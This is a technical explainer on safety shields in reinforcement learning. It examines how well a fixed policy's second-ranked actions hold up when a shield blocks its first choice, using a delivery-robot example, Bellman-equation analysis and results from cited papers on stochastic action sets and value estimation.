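# How reliable a fixed policy's second-ranked actions are when its first choice is blocked

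## What happens when a policy's first choice is blocked

Shielding is a safety technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a filter that runs alongside the agent and blocks certain actions in certain situations. It leaves the agent unchanged, so engineers can add one after training. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write that a trained agent may need a shield because the real world differs from the simulator in which it learned, or because its training included no hard safety rules.

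When an agent's first choice is blocked, it still has to do something, and the obvious candidate is its second choice. But training mostly works on the first choice, and the agent's scores for other actions may contain little information about how good those actions are. How reliable these scores are depends on their type and how training produced them.

### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), breaks time into steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t \in S$, a description of its situation, and chooses an action $a_t$ from the finite set $A(s_t)$ available in that state. The state then changes to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Suppose a delivery robot is at a road crossing. Its state might include its position, the traffic and the address on the parcel. It can cross, wait,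 take a detour or park, and it receives a reward for delivering the parcel.

Later rewards count for less than early ones. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent's aim is to make the expected value of the discounted sum as large as possible:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. Stanford's course notes *0. RL Basics* give a rule of thumb that the effective horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is ten for the robot and a hundred for an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$.

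A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns a probability to each action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$, though many policies put all the probability on one action. A policy is fixed when its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, no longer change.

Some policies rest on Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

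$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

An agent that learns Q-values normally takes the greedy action, which is the one with the largest Q-value. Its stored Q-values are estimates and may differ from the true values.

Other policies use a neural network that outputs a raw score for each action, called a logit, $z_a = f_\theta(s)_a$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

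$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, compares such a policy to a classifier over actions. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The last two add up to 0.335, the leftover probability that the policy gives to actions other than its first choice. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, so a logit has no natural unit, whereas a Q-value is measured in units of reward. A policy can therefore have sensible logits without estimating what its actions are worth.

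### Two places for a shield

In its simplest form, a shield is a yes-or-no function. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), the shield assigns 1 to a safe state-action pair and 0 to an unsafe one. For discrete actions, the shield may simply be an action mask, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and overrides it if it isn't allowed. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed both in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* and pointed out that a post-shield works even with a fixed policy.

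To work under a pre-shield, an agent must accept the list of allowed actions as an input and choose only from that list. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls such an agent "pre-shield-ready". An agent under a post-shield doesn't need this ability. The safety rule can be identical in both cases, and *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both shields from the same set of permitted actions. They differ in whether the replacement action is picked inside the agent, as with a pre-shield, or outside it.

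### What can stand in for the blocked action

With a fixed policy, there are three main substitutes for a blocked action. The first is the runner-up, the highest-ranked action by Q-value or logit that the shield still allows.

If a policy assigns probabilities to actions, the program can also choose at random. It sets the probabilities of the blocked actions to zero, renormalises the rest so that they sum to one, and draws from the result. In the example with three logits, blocking the top action leaves the other two with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) builds its shields on this operation. If the policy gave the safe actions no probability at all, the paper defines the draw as uniform over those actions.

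The remaining substitute does not depend on the policy's numbers. The designer picks one safe action in advance, such as stopping, and the system runs it whenever the shield blocks the first choice.

Jin and colleagues found that existing shields commonly either sample safe actions at random or hand control to a fixed fallback controller. Neither method accounts for how well each safe action serves the agent's goal.

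*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) requires a shielded policy to take only allowed actions and to depart from the original policy only where the shield forbids the original choice. These conditions don't determine the replacement action, which "depends on the implementation of the RL agent". The paper's own agent uses Q-learning with a table that holds one Q-value for every state and action, and it chooses the allowed action with the highest Q-value in that state.

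So they take the second-ranked action, but from an agent that is still learning. If the table overrates that action, the agent will try it and experience can correct the entry. In the same experiments, Brorholt and colleagues recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes, and these updates temporarily lowered the agent's reward in three of the five test environments. They attribute the drop at the first update to a very different shield amounting to a different environment. Reward recovered as the policy adapted, which a fixed policy cannot do.

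Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a software library that supports both placements. The user supplies the post-shield's replacement rule, for which Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the allowed action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Their experiments do not compare these options because they use the pre-shield, which gives the algorithm a mask (one yes-or-no entry per action) at every training step.

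Masking an action throughout training is different from masking it in a finished policy. If "cross" had been masked at the robot's crossing from the first training episode, the robot would have been trained to choose between waiting, detouring and parking, and the best of these would have been its first choice in that state. When the mask is added after training, the robot has to rely on a ranking that it seldom or never had to act on before.

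The difference can be large. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested it on a simulated car that has to follow another car closely without hitting it. (They use "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for shields applied before and after *training*, unlike the usage above.) The average cost was 6,912 when the shield was present during training, and 11,371 when it was added to a finished policy and replaced blocked actions with random allowed ones. They attribute the gap to the finished policy's strategy, which may conflict with the shield and so make each intervention more damaging. The comparison doesn't show whether a better replacement rule would have closed the gap.

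### The robot at the crossing

The delivery robot has a fixed policy. In its current state, its Q-values are 10 for crossing, 9 for waiting, 6 for taking the detour and 2 for parking. These values are exact for the robot as trained, without a shield. A shield has just blocked crossing, and the designers have chosen parking as the fixed safe action.

To compare substitutes we need a measure of what a bad one costs. Runner-up regret, which is not a standard term in the shielding literature, is the true value of the best allowed action minus the true value of the action that the system actually substitutes:

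$$\text{regret}(s, \tilde a) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{ok}}(s)} Q_{\text{true}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{true}}(s,\tilde a)$$

Here $A_{\text{ok}}(s)$ is the set of allowed actions and $\tilde a$ is the substitute. "True" refers to the actual expected discounted reward with the shield in place, not the agent's stored estimate. Regret is zero when the substitute is the best allowed action. Regret excludes the loss from blocking the original action, since no replacement rule could avoid it.

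Suppose for the moment that the robot's values still hold with the shield on.

| Action | Q-value | Under the shield | Regret if substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | forbidden | – |
| Wait | 9 | allowed (runner-up) | 0 |
| Detour | 6 | allowed | 3 |
| Park | 2 | allowed (fixed safe action) | 7 |

On these figures, the second-ranked action is a perfect substitute for the blocked first choice, and parking leads to high regret. Picking uniformly at random among the three allowed actions would give an expected regret of about 3.3, less than half that of always parking.

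### Order, size and safety

Whether anyone should believe such a table is really several questions, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

Taking the runner-up relies only on the order of the allowed actions. If waiting is the best of them and is ranked that way, the robot picks correctly even when its stored values are far off. It would wait whether it had stored 900, 600 and 200 or 59, 56 and 52.

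The sizes of the numbers matter when someone compares the runner-up with the fixed safe action. Suppose the true values were 3 for waiting, 2.5 for the detour and 2 for parking. The order would be the same as before, but parking would be worth only 1 less than waiting instead of 7 less, and an operator might gladly accept that loss for an action whose behaviour is well understood. A renormalised draw also depends on sizes, because the ratios between the probabilities determine how often each action is chosen.

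The second-ranked action may also be unsafe. A Q-value measures expected reward, so it doesn't reflect dangers that the training reward left out. The robot's Q-value for waiting could be 9 even if the waiting spot lies in the path of turning lorries. The shield has to provide the protection, but an action it allows is not necessarily safe. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, an action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed a threshold that the user sets, and the calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones. Heck and colleagues show a further weakness in a common type of shield that judges each action separately. With a limit of 0.1 on the probability of disaster, such a shield can allow two successive actions that together exceed the limit.

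How far ahead the shield looks also matters. In one test environment from the adaptive-shielding paper by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but has a small risk of an accident at every step. When the shield looked between 6 and 75 steps ahead, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, it detected the danger and no episodes were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

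## Why exact action values can still give the wrong second choice

The regrets in the table for the robot at the crossing are based on the assumption that the robot's Q-values still hold with the shield on. They may not, even if the robot has learned every Q-value exactly, because a Q-value includes the rewards of later actions, and the shield may block some of those actions too.

For an agent that acts as well as possible, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

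$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{b \in A(s')} Q^*(s',b)\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. That best action can be any action in $A(s')$, including one that a shield would forbid.

The robot's Q-value of 9 for waiting follows from this equation. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the robot at the crossing, where it can cross one step later for a value of 10, so the value of waiting is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. That value is right only if the robot then crosses. If we assume that the detour and parking both take the robot away from the crossing for good, their values don't depend on whether it can cross.

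### Taking the second choice once or every time

The same thing happens with any action that isn't the best in its state. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) points out that the optimal Q-value of such an action is the expected return for an agent that takes it now but goes back to its first choice whenever it returns to that state.

In their example, an agent with an endless supply of cake can eat or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining gives no reward and has a value of 0. The numbers are chosen so that eating is slightly worse, with an optimal Q-value of $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. That Q-value assumes the agent eats once and abstains from then on. Always eating has a value of $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, or about $-1.8\varepsilon$ with a discount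 factor of 0.9.

Bellemare and colleagues consider this mismatch harmless when the Q-values are exact, because then only the values of the best actions matter. (They are concerned with estimation error, and to counter it they propose update rules that widen the gap between the best action and the rest.) But a shield makes the other values matter too. If it blocked abstaining, the agent would have to eat at every step, and the stored value of $-\varepsilon$ would understate the harm by almost half.

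*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network's Q-values don't change when the policy changes, unless someone retrains the network. It gives the example of picking up a key, which is pointless if the policy doesn't then open the door. If a shield blocked opening the door, the key would be worthless, but the agent's Q-value for picking it up would be as high as before.

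### A crossing that stays closed

Suppose the shield permanently blocks crossing. The robot takes its second-ranked action, which is to wait. One step later it is in the same state with the same actions allowed, and because its policy is fixed, it waits again. It never delivers the parcel, so waiting is worth 0.

The detour is still worth 6, so the regret of waiting is 6. Parking is worth 2, so its regret is only 4. This means that parking, the fixed safe action that looked worst in the original table, is now better than waiting, the runner-up. Even choosing uniformly at random among waiting, detouring and parking at every step would be worth about 3.8, because the robot would soon leave the crossing by detouring or parking.

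Most of the loss comes from waiting repeatedly. If the robot waited once and then took the detour, it would get $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, only 0.6 less than if it took the detour immediately.

Many blocks are neither permanent nor over in one step. Suppose the shield allows crossing with probability $q$ at each visit, independently of earlier visits. This could happen if its decision depends on a sensor reading that the robot's state doesn't include. Let $W$ be the value of waiting until crossing is allowed. At the next step the robot either crosses, for a value of 10, or has to wait again:

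$$W = 0.9\left[10q + (1-q)W\right] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = \frac{9q}{0.1 + 0.9q}$$

Waiting beats the detour when $W$ is greater than 6, which happens when $q$ is greater than 1/6.

| Probability that crossing is allowed ($q$) | Value of waiting | Best allowed action | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | Wait | 0 |
| 1/6 | 6.0 | Wait or detour | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | Detour | 1.3 |
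| 0.02 | 1.5 | Detour | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | Detour | 6 |

The robot's stored Q-value for waiting is 9 in every row, but this is exact only in the top row, where crossing is always allowed from the next step on. Ranking waiting above parking is still correct when the shield blocks crossing four times out of five. It is wrong when $q$ is below 1/36, because waiting is then worth less than parking.

### Planning for actions that may be unavailable

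*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) presents a general theory of this problem. The work was motivated by online advertising and recommender systems, where an advert may be unavailable because its campaign has expired or is short of budget, but the mathematics also applies to a shield.

The model starts with an ordinary MDP. Each time the agent reaches a state $s$, the environment draws the set of available actions from a probability distribution $P_s$, and the agent must choose from that set. The distribution can differ between states, but it can't depend on anything that happened before the agent reached the current state. At least one action is always available. Rewards and transitions are the same as in the original MDP.

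They illustrate it with two states. In state 1 the agent can choose Stay, which keeps it there, or Go, which takes it to state 2. Both are always available and earn 1/2. In state 2 it can choose Down, which is always available and earns 0, or Up, which earns 1 but is available only with probability $p$. Both lead back to state 1.

Suppose someone calculates the Q-values as if Up were always available, and the agent then takes the highest-ranked available action in each state. Go ranks above Stay, because the agent would earn 1/2 and 1 alternately if Up were always available. In fact, it alternately earns 1/2 and an average of $p$. When $p$ is below 1/2, it would do better to stay in state 1 and earn 1/2 at every step.

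With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 5. An agent that always goes, starting from state 1, gets $(0.5 + 0.9p)/0.19$, which is about 7.4 if Up is always available, 3.6 if $p$ is 0.2 and 2.6 if Up is never available. In the last case, it loses nearly half the value it would have got by staying.

In state 2, the agent correctly takes Up when it is available and Down when Up is blocked, so its runner-up regret there is zero. Its mistake is choosing Go in state 1, where both actions are available. A better replacement rule can't correct this, because a post-shield uses the rule only after blocking an action.

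The robot can make the same mistake before it reaches the crossing. Suppose that one step earlier it chooses between the road to the crossing, worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and a road to a footbridge, worth 8. It takes the road to the crossing. If the shield always blocks crossing, the robot's best option there is the detour, so that road is worth only 5.4, well below the footbridge's 8. The shield doesn't intervene at the junction because both roads are safe.

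Boutilier and colleagues also tested the effect on a road network in the San Francisco Bay Area. A traveller had to find the shortest route between two points when a bridge was open with probability $p$ and every other road with probability 0.5. The traveller could always wait, for a fixed penalty. They compared a policy that accounted for closures with one calculated as if every road were open. The policy that accounted for closures built more redundancy into its routes, and its expected travel time increased gradually as the bridge became less reliable.

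### How the substitute affects earlier choices

The best action in a state can also depend on what the system does when it blocks a later action. *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has to get from A to C. It can take a safe path with a penalty of 2, or go through B with no penalty. The way from B to C is open with probability $p$ at each step.

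If the agent can see whether the way is open, it waits at a cost of 1 per step until it can move on. The expected cost is $(1-p)/p$, so going through B is better than the safe path when $p > 1/3$. In another version, the agent can't see which actions are available. It tries to move on, and a low-level controller, which works like a post-shield, replaces each forbidden attempt with a forced wait that costs 2. This doubles the expected cost, so going through B is better only when $p > 1/2$.

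When $p$ is 0.4, for example, the right choice at A depends on how the system handles a block at B. Drago and colleagues prove that the best policy with an override can never do better than the best policy that is given the available actions before choosing. This is because a policy combined with an override is one way of choosing from the available actions, and the best policy that is given those actions is at least as good as any other way of choosing from them.

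The Q-values of a fixed policy trained without a shield don't account for either arrangement. At A, they are calculated as if the way from B were always open.

### One ranking for each state

Despite these problems, taking the highest-ranked available action is the right kind of rule in the model of Boutilier and colleagues. They proved that there is always an optimal policy that gives each state one fixed ordering of the actions and takes the first one available. In state 2 of their example, the ordering is Up, then Down.

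With ten actions there are 1,023 non-empty sets of available actions, and an optimal policy might have needed a separate choice for each. The theorem shows that a single list covers all of them.

The proof relies on an action's value not depending on which other actions are available at the same time. Suppose no single ordering were optimal in some state. Then two available sets would both contain some actions $j$ and $k$, with $j$ the best choice from one set and $k$ the best choice from the other. At least one of these preferences would have to be strict, since a tie could be settled the same way in both sets. But after the agent takes $j$, the next state depends only on the current state and $j$, and the next available set depends only on the next state. So $j$ has the same value in both sets. The same is true of $k$, so their ranking can't change from one set to the other.

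The values that determine the ordering have to take blocking into account. They satisfy a modified version of the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*_{\text{block}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{A' \sim P_{s'}}\left[\max_{b \in A'} Q^*_{\text{block}}(s',b)\right]\right]$$

The maximum now covers only the actions in the available set $A'$, and the equation averages over the sets that might occur in the next state. The original equation is the special case in which every action is always available.

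The robot's correct ranking is cross, wait, detour, park when $q$ is above 1/6. It is cross, detour, wait, park when $q$ is between 1/36 and 1/6, and cross, detour, park, wait when $q$ is below 1/36. The stored Q-values always rank waiting second, so a shield that blocks crossing more often can make the robot's second choice wrong even if the robot and the roads stay the same.

### When the right order depends on what else is blocked

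The theorem assumes that the available actions depend only on the current state. A shield that uses only the current state meets this condition, because it allows the same actions every time the agent is in that state. The condition fails when a block helps predict future blocks even when the current state is known.

Suppose the shield sometimes blocks crossing because a lorry is passing, and the road is clear one step later. At other times the police have closed the street for the day, and the shield blocks both crossing and parking. If the robot's state doesn't record the closure, the robot can only tell the two cases apart by which actions are available. It should wait if parking is allowed and take the detour if parking is blocked. Waiting and detouring are available in both cases, so any fixed ranking will put them in the wrong order in one case.

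One remedy is to include the set of available actions in the state. The theorem then isn't needed, but the number of states can grow by a factor of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of actions.

Drago and colleagues show that an agent can lose much more reward while learning when the availability of actions depends on the previous step. They measure regret as the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy, which is a different quantity from runner-up regret. When availability doesn't depend on the past, their algorithm's regret over a long enough run grows roughly as $H\sqrt{SAT}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of decisions. This is the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning. When availability can depend on the previous step, regret in the worst case is at least of the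 order of $H\sqrt{SAT\,2^{A/2}}$, which is larger by a factor of 32 when there are 20 actions.

Their worst case is a problem in which the agent can use each action only once. After it has used half of them, the reward it can still expect may depend on exactly which ones are left, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. Real shields may be much more regular.

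Lasting blocks are also central to the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller must cross a road network where some roads turn out to be closed. Boutilier and colleagues credit the problem to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, who showed that it is computationally intractable under weak assumptions about closures. In a later version by Polychronopoulos and Tsitsiklis, closures are random but a road found closed stays closed for the rest of the journey, whereas in the model of Boutilier and colleagues it might be open on the next visit.

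A robot that doesn't remember closures can go round in circles. Suppose it can also drive round the block and return to the crossing two steps later. Without a shield, this is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, which is more than the detour. If the shield blocks both crossing and waiting, the highest-valued remaining action is to drive round the block. If crossing is closed all day, the robot will keep driving round the block and returning to the crossing. A rule that only checks whether the robot has stopped wouldn't detect this loop, because the robot is still moving.

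### When the original ranking is good enough

The ranking causes no such trouble in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards but its choices don't affect any later state. In the "sleeping" version, some actions are unavailable in some rounds. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits*, compare a learner with the best fixed ordering of the actions. *One Arrow, Two Kills* (2022) defines the learner's regret against an ordering $\sigma$ as

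$$R_T(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\ell_t(k_t) - \ell_t(\sigma(S_t))\right]$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss in round $t$, $k_t$ is the action the learner chose, and $\sigma(S_t)$ is the highest-ranked action in the available set $S_t$.

Boutilier and colleagues call the optimal policy for a sleeping bandit trivial when the reward distributions are known, since the agent should always take the best available action. A bandit has no later state in which another block could reduce the value of that action. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* that sequential problems are harder because a decision also influences which actions will be available in the future.

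A sequential problem can still resemble a bandit when an action is blocked. If the shield blocks one action once and never intervenes again, the original Q-values of the remaining actions are exactly right, because the agent can follow its first choices from then on. They are also right if every possible substitute leads to a part of the environment where the shield won't block any action the policy would choose.

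The ranking can survive some later blocking as well. Let $L(a)$ be the amount by which future blocks reduce the value of action $a$. The runner-up $a_2$ is still the best allowed action if, for every other allowed action $b$,

$$L(a_2) - L(b) \le Q(s,a_2) - Q(s,b)$$

If future blocks reduce every action's value by the same amount, the order doesn't change. In the robot's case, they reduce only the value of waiting, which is 3 higher than the detour's, so the order changes only if the reduction is more than 3.

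If the robot will be able to cross $n$ steps from now, waiting is worth $10 \times 0.9^n$, or about 6.6 for four steps and 5.9 for five. The runner-up, waiting, is therefore the right choice for a block of up to four steps, and the detour is better for a longer one.

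## Value estimates for actions the agent rarely took

The delivery robot's stored Q-values have so far been exact for a robot without a shield. A real agent has to estimate its Q-values from experience, most of which comes from taking its first-choice actions.

### One value at a time

Q-learning, the standard algorithm for this, starts with arbitrary values and adjusts one of them after each step. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then makes this update:

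$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the target and the stored value. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the update removes.

Early in training, the robot might have stored values of 10 for crossing and 5 for waiting, with a learning rate of 0.1. It waits, earns nothing and is still at the crossing. The target is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the error is 4, so the value of waiting rises to 5.4. The values of crossing, detouring and parking don't change, because the robot learned nothing about them.

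The agent has to take an action to get evidence about it. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With four actions and ε at 10%, each non-greedy action gets 2.5% of the visits. After 10,000 visits to a state in which the greedy action never changed, the agent has about 250 samples of each alternative and 9,250 of its first choice.

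If the samples are equally noisy and the agent averages them, the standard error of each estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The ratio of the standard errors is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{9250}{250}} = \sqrt{37} \approx 6.1$$

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the same square-root rule to bound the sampling error of a target.

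A standard error six times as large as the one for crossing may still be small enough to rank the alternatives correctly. If single samples have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.10 for crossing and 0.63 for each alternative. When the shield blocks crossing, the robot has to compare two of the poorly sampled actions, and the standard error of their difference is 0.89. That is small enough to distinguish waiting from the detour if their true values are 3 apart. If they were 0.5 apart, the robot would get the order wrong about 29% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

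Many states get far fewer than 10,000 visits. After 100 visits, the robot has tried each alternative two or three times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate still contains 73% to 81% of its arbitrary starting value. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes that Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values only with infinitely many visits to every action in every state. A fixed policy's training stopped long before that, so the guarantee does not apply to its estimates.

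Broader exploration can give much better alternatives. In an inventory problem from *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), the agent chose actions uniformly at random and covered the whole state space. Most of the remaining error in its learned values was a common upward shift of about 0.1, which doesn't change how the actions rank.

### What a neural network fills in

A table of Q-values is impractical when there are too many states to visit. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for every action. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* that training on one action also changes the values of the others, because all the values depend on the same internal features.

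Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina (2020), in *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines*, use an approximation that separates the direct and indirect effects. Let $x$ and $y$ stand for state-action pairs. One training step changes the value of $x$ by about

$$\Delta Q(x) \approx \alpha \sum_{y} K(x,y)\,\rho(y)\,\delta(y)$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the share of the training data that comes from $y$, $\delta(y)$ is the average temporal-difference error at $y$, and $K(x,y)$ is how strongly training on $y$ moves the value of $x$. In a table, $K$ is 1 when $x$ and $y$ are the same pair and 0 otherwise.

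For a rarely taken action, the indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. Suppose the agent waits in 2.5% of the data from the crossing and crosses in 92.5%. If $K$ is 1 for waiting's effect on itself and 0.2 for crossing's effect on waiting, multiplying each share by its $K$ gives weights of 0.025 and 0.185. An error in the value of crossing then changes the value of waiting over seven times as much as an equal error in waiting's own value.

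This generalisation often helps, since actions in the same state tend to have similar values, but the resulting value is still a guess. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the mistakes this causes extrapolation error. If a state-action pair is missing from the data, the error in its value depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network fits that data. Researchers usually associate the problem with agents that learn from fixed datasets, but *For SALE* (2023) also reports it in agents that collect their own data.

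### Why errors in the second choice can last

An agent that is still learning can correct an overrated first choice by taking it, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that this can also correct extrapolation errors.

An overrated second choice may not be corrected this way. Suppose the robot has stored a value of 9.5 for parking, whose true value is 2. Crossing is still ranked first at 10, so the robot crosses and the error doesn't affect its performance. The robot can discover the error only through occasional random exploration. If training ends before it does, and a shield later blocks crossing, the robot parks when it could have waited, with a regret of 7 if the block lasts one step. Because the policy is fixed, the robot will make the same mistake the next time crossing is blocked.

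An action's value estimate can stay inaccurate even when the agent takes the action often. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the way new data fix old mistakes. This works well when the agent learns from true returns, but a Q-learning target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, more visits only make the network fit the wrong target more closely, and the error may come from a state the agent rarely reaches.

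One experiment in small grid worlds ruled out sampling error by training on every possible transition, weighted by how often the agent's policy would produce it. The average error against the exact Q-values still rose or fluctuated for long periods. It fell smoothly when all state-action pairs had equal weight, and also when the policy's weighting was kept but the values were stored in a table. The problem therefore came from the combination of uneven data and generalisation.

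Their remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. It substantially improved performance in several difficult tasks, but *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that reweighting in general can't reconstruct state-action pairs that are absent from the data.

### Two agents with the same experience

If experience determined the value of every action, two networks trained on the same experience should agree on those values. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, an active agent learned from its own play. A passive agent, with different random starting weights, learned from the same data in the same order but played only in evaluations.

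The passive agents generally performed much worse than the active ones. Ostrovski and colleagues observed informally that the two networks tended to give similar values to the active agent's first choices, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the networks' first choices differed in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

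Some of this disagreement may have been harmless, because two networks can easily rank nearly equal actions differently, but the passive agents' poor scores suggest that much of it was harmful. The experiment doesn't measure how good the active agent's own second choices were, which would require forcing the agent to take them.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers stopped training an agent partway and let it keep playing with fixed weights. They then trained an exact copy of it on the data from that play. The copy started with the same skill, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

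The collapse also happened when the copy learned to predict the returns that the original agent received, without using its own estimates or taking a maximum, so Q-learning's targets weren't the root cause. The copy's predictions for the data became accurate, but its values for rarely taken actions became inaccurate, and some were too high.

More random exploration by the active agent narrowed the gap between the agents, but extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's data with its own experience helped considerably, and an even mix removed the gap. To improve a fixed policy's second choices, the policy therefore needs to try those actions, since further training on logs of its normal behaviour is unlikely to help.

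### Learned values compared with exact ones

Andrews and colleagues compared learned values with exact Q-values on two problems small enough for them to calculate the exact values. They ran the deep Q-learning program from Stable Baselines, a software library, with its default settings. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first tenth of training.

In FrozenLake, an agent has to cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole. It can try to go left, down, right or up, but it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. These are the values in the square to the right of the start:

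| Action | Learned value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 52.9 | 49.4 |
| Down | 43.3 | 33.1 |
| Right | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Left | 37.5 | 34.0 |

The first choice, up, is correct, and its value is off by only 3.5. But the agent ranks left last when it should be second. Andrews and colleagues attribute the wrong order to the agent rarely selecting the other actions and so rarely training on them. If a shield blocked the first choice once, though, choosing down would have a regret of only 0.9.

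The rest of their FrozenLake results are more encouraging for second choices than this example. In the 11 squares that are neither holes nor the goal, the learned value is off by an average of 3.0 for the first choice and 6.7 for the second. Yet in 10 of the 11, the agent's second choice is the best remaining action or tied for best. This is only one small game, but it shows that actions can be ranked correctly despite large errors in their values.

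The sizes of the estimates are less trustworthy. In one square, the agent's stored values are 40.1 for left and 38.0 for down, so the two actions look almost equally good, but their exact values are 35.5 and 20.1. A system that used the stored value to compare down with a fixed safe action worth 30 would wrongly choose down.

In the other problem, TrafficLight, there are two queues of cars, and the agent can either keep the current light or switch to the next one. Most mistakes are easy to undo, so the exact values of the two actions are close. The estimates ranked the actions in the wrong order in 2 of the 16 states with listed values.

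In one of these states, two cars are waiting at a red light and the lane with the green light is empty. Switching the light is worth −1,472 and keeping it is worth −1,490, so the agent should switch. It had learned values of −1,243 for switching and −1,139 for keeping, so it kept the light. Both errors were more than ten times the true difference, and the error was larger for keeping the light, the action the agent normally took. The agent had visited this state often, so a lack of visits doesn't explain the failure. Because the agent has only two actions, a shield that blocked its first choice here would make it switch, which would improve its behaviour.

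Andrews and colleagues traced the problem to the network's updates. Keeping the light in this state produced temporal-difference errors with a magnitude of about 10 or about 300, depending on whether another car joined the queue. If the values had been stored in a table, the larger errors would have caused changes about 30 times as big as the smaller ones did. The network's changes averaged 0.07 for the smaller errors and 0.10 for the larger ones.

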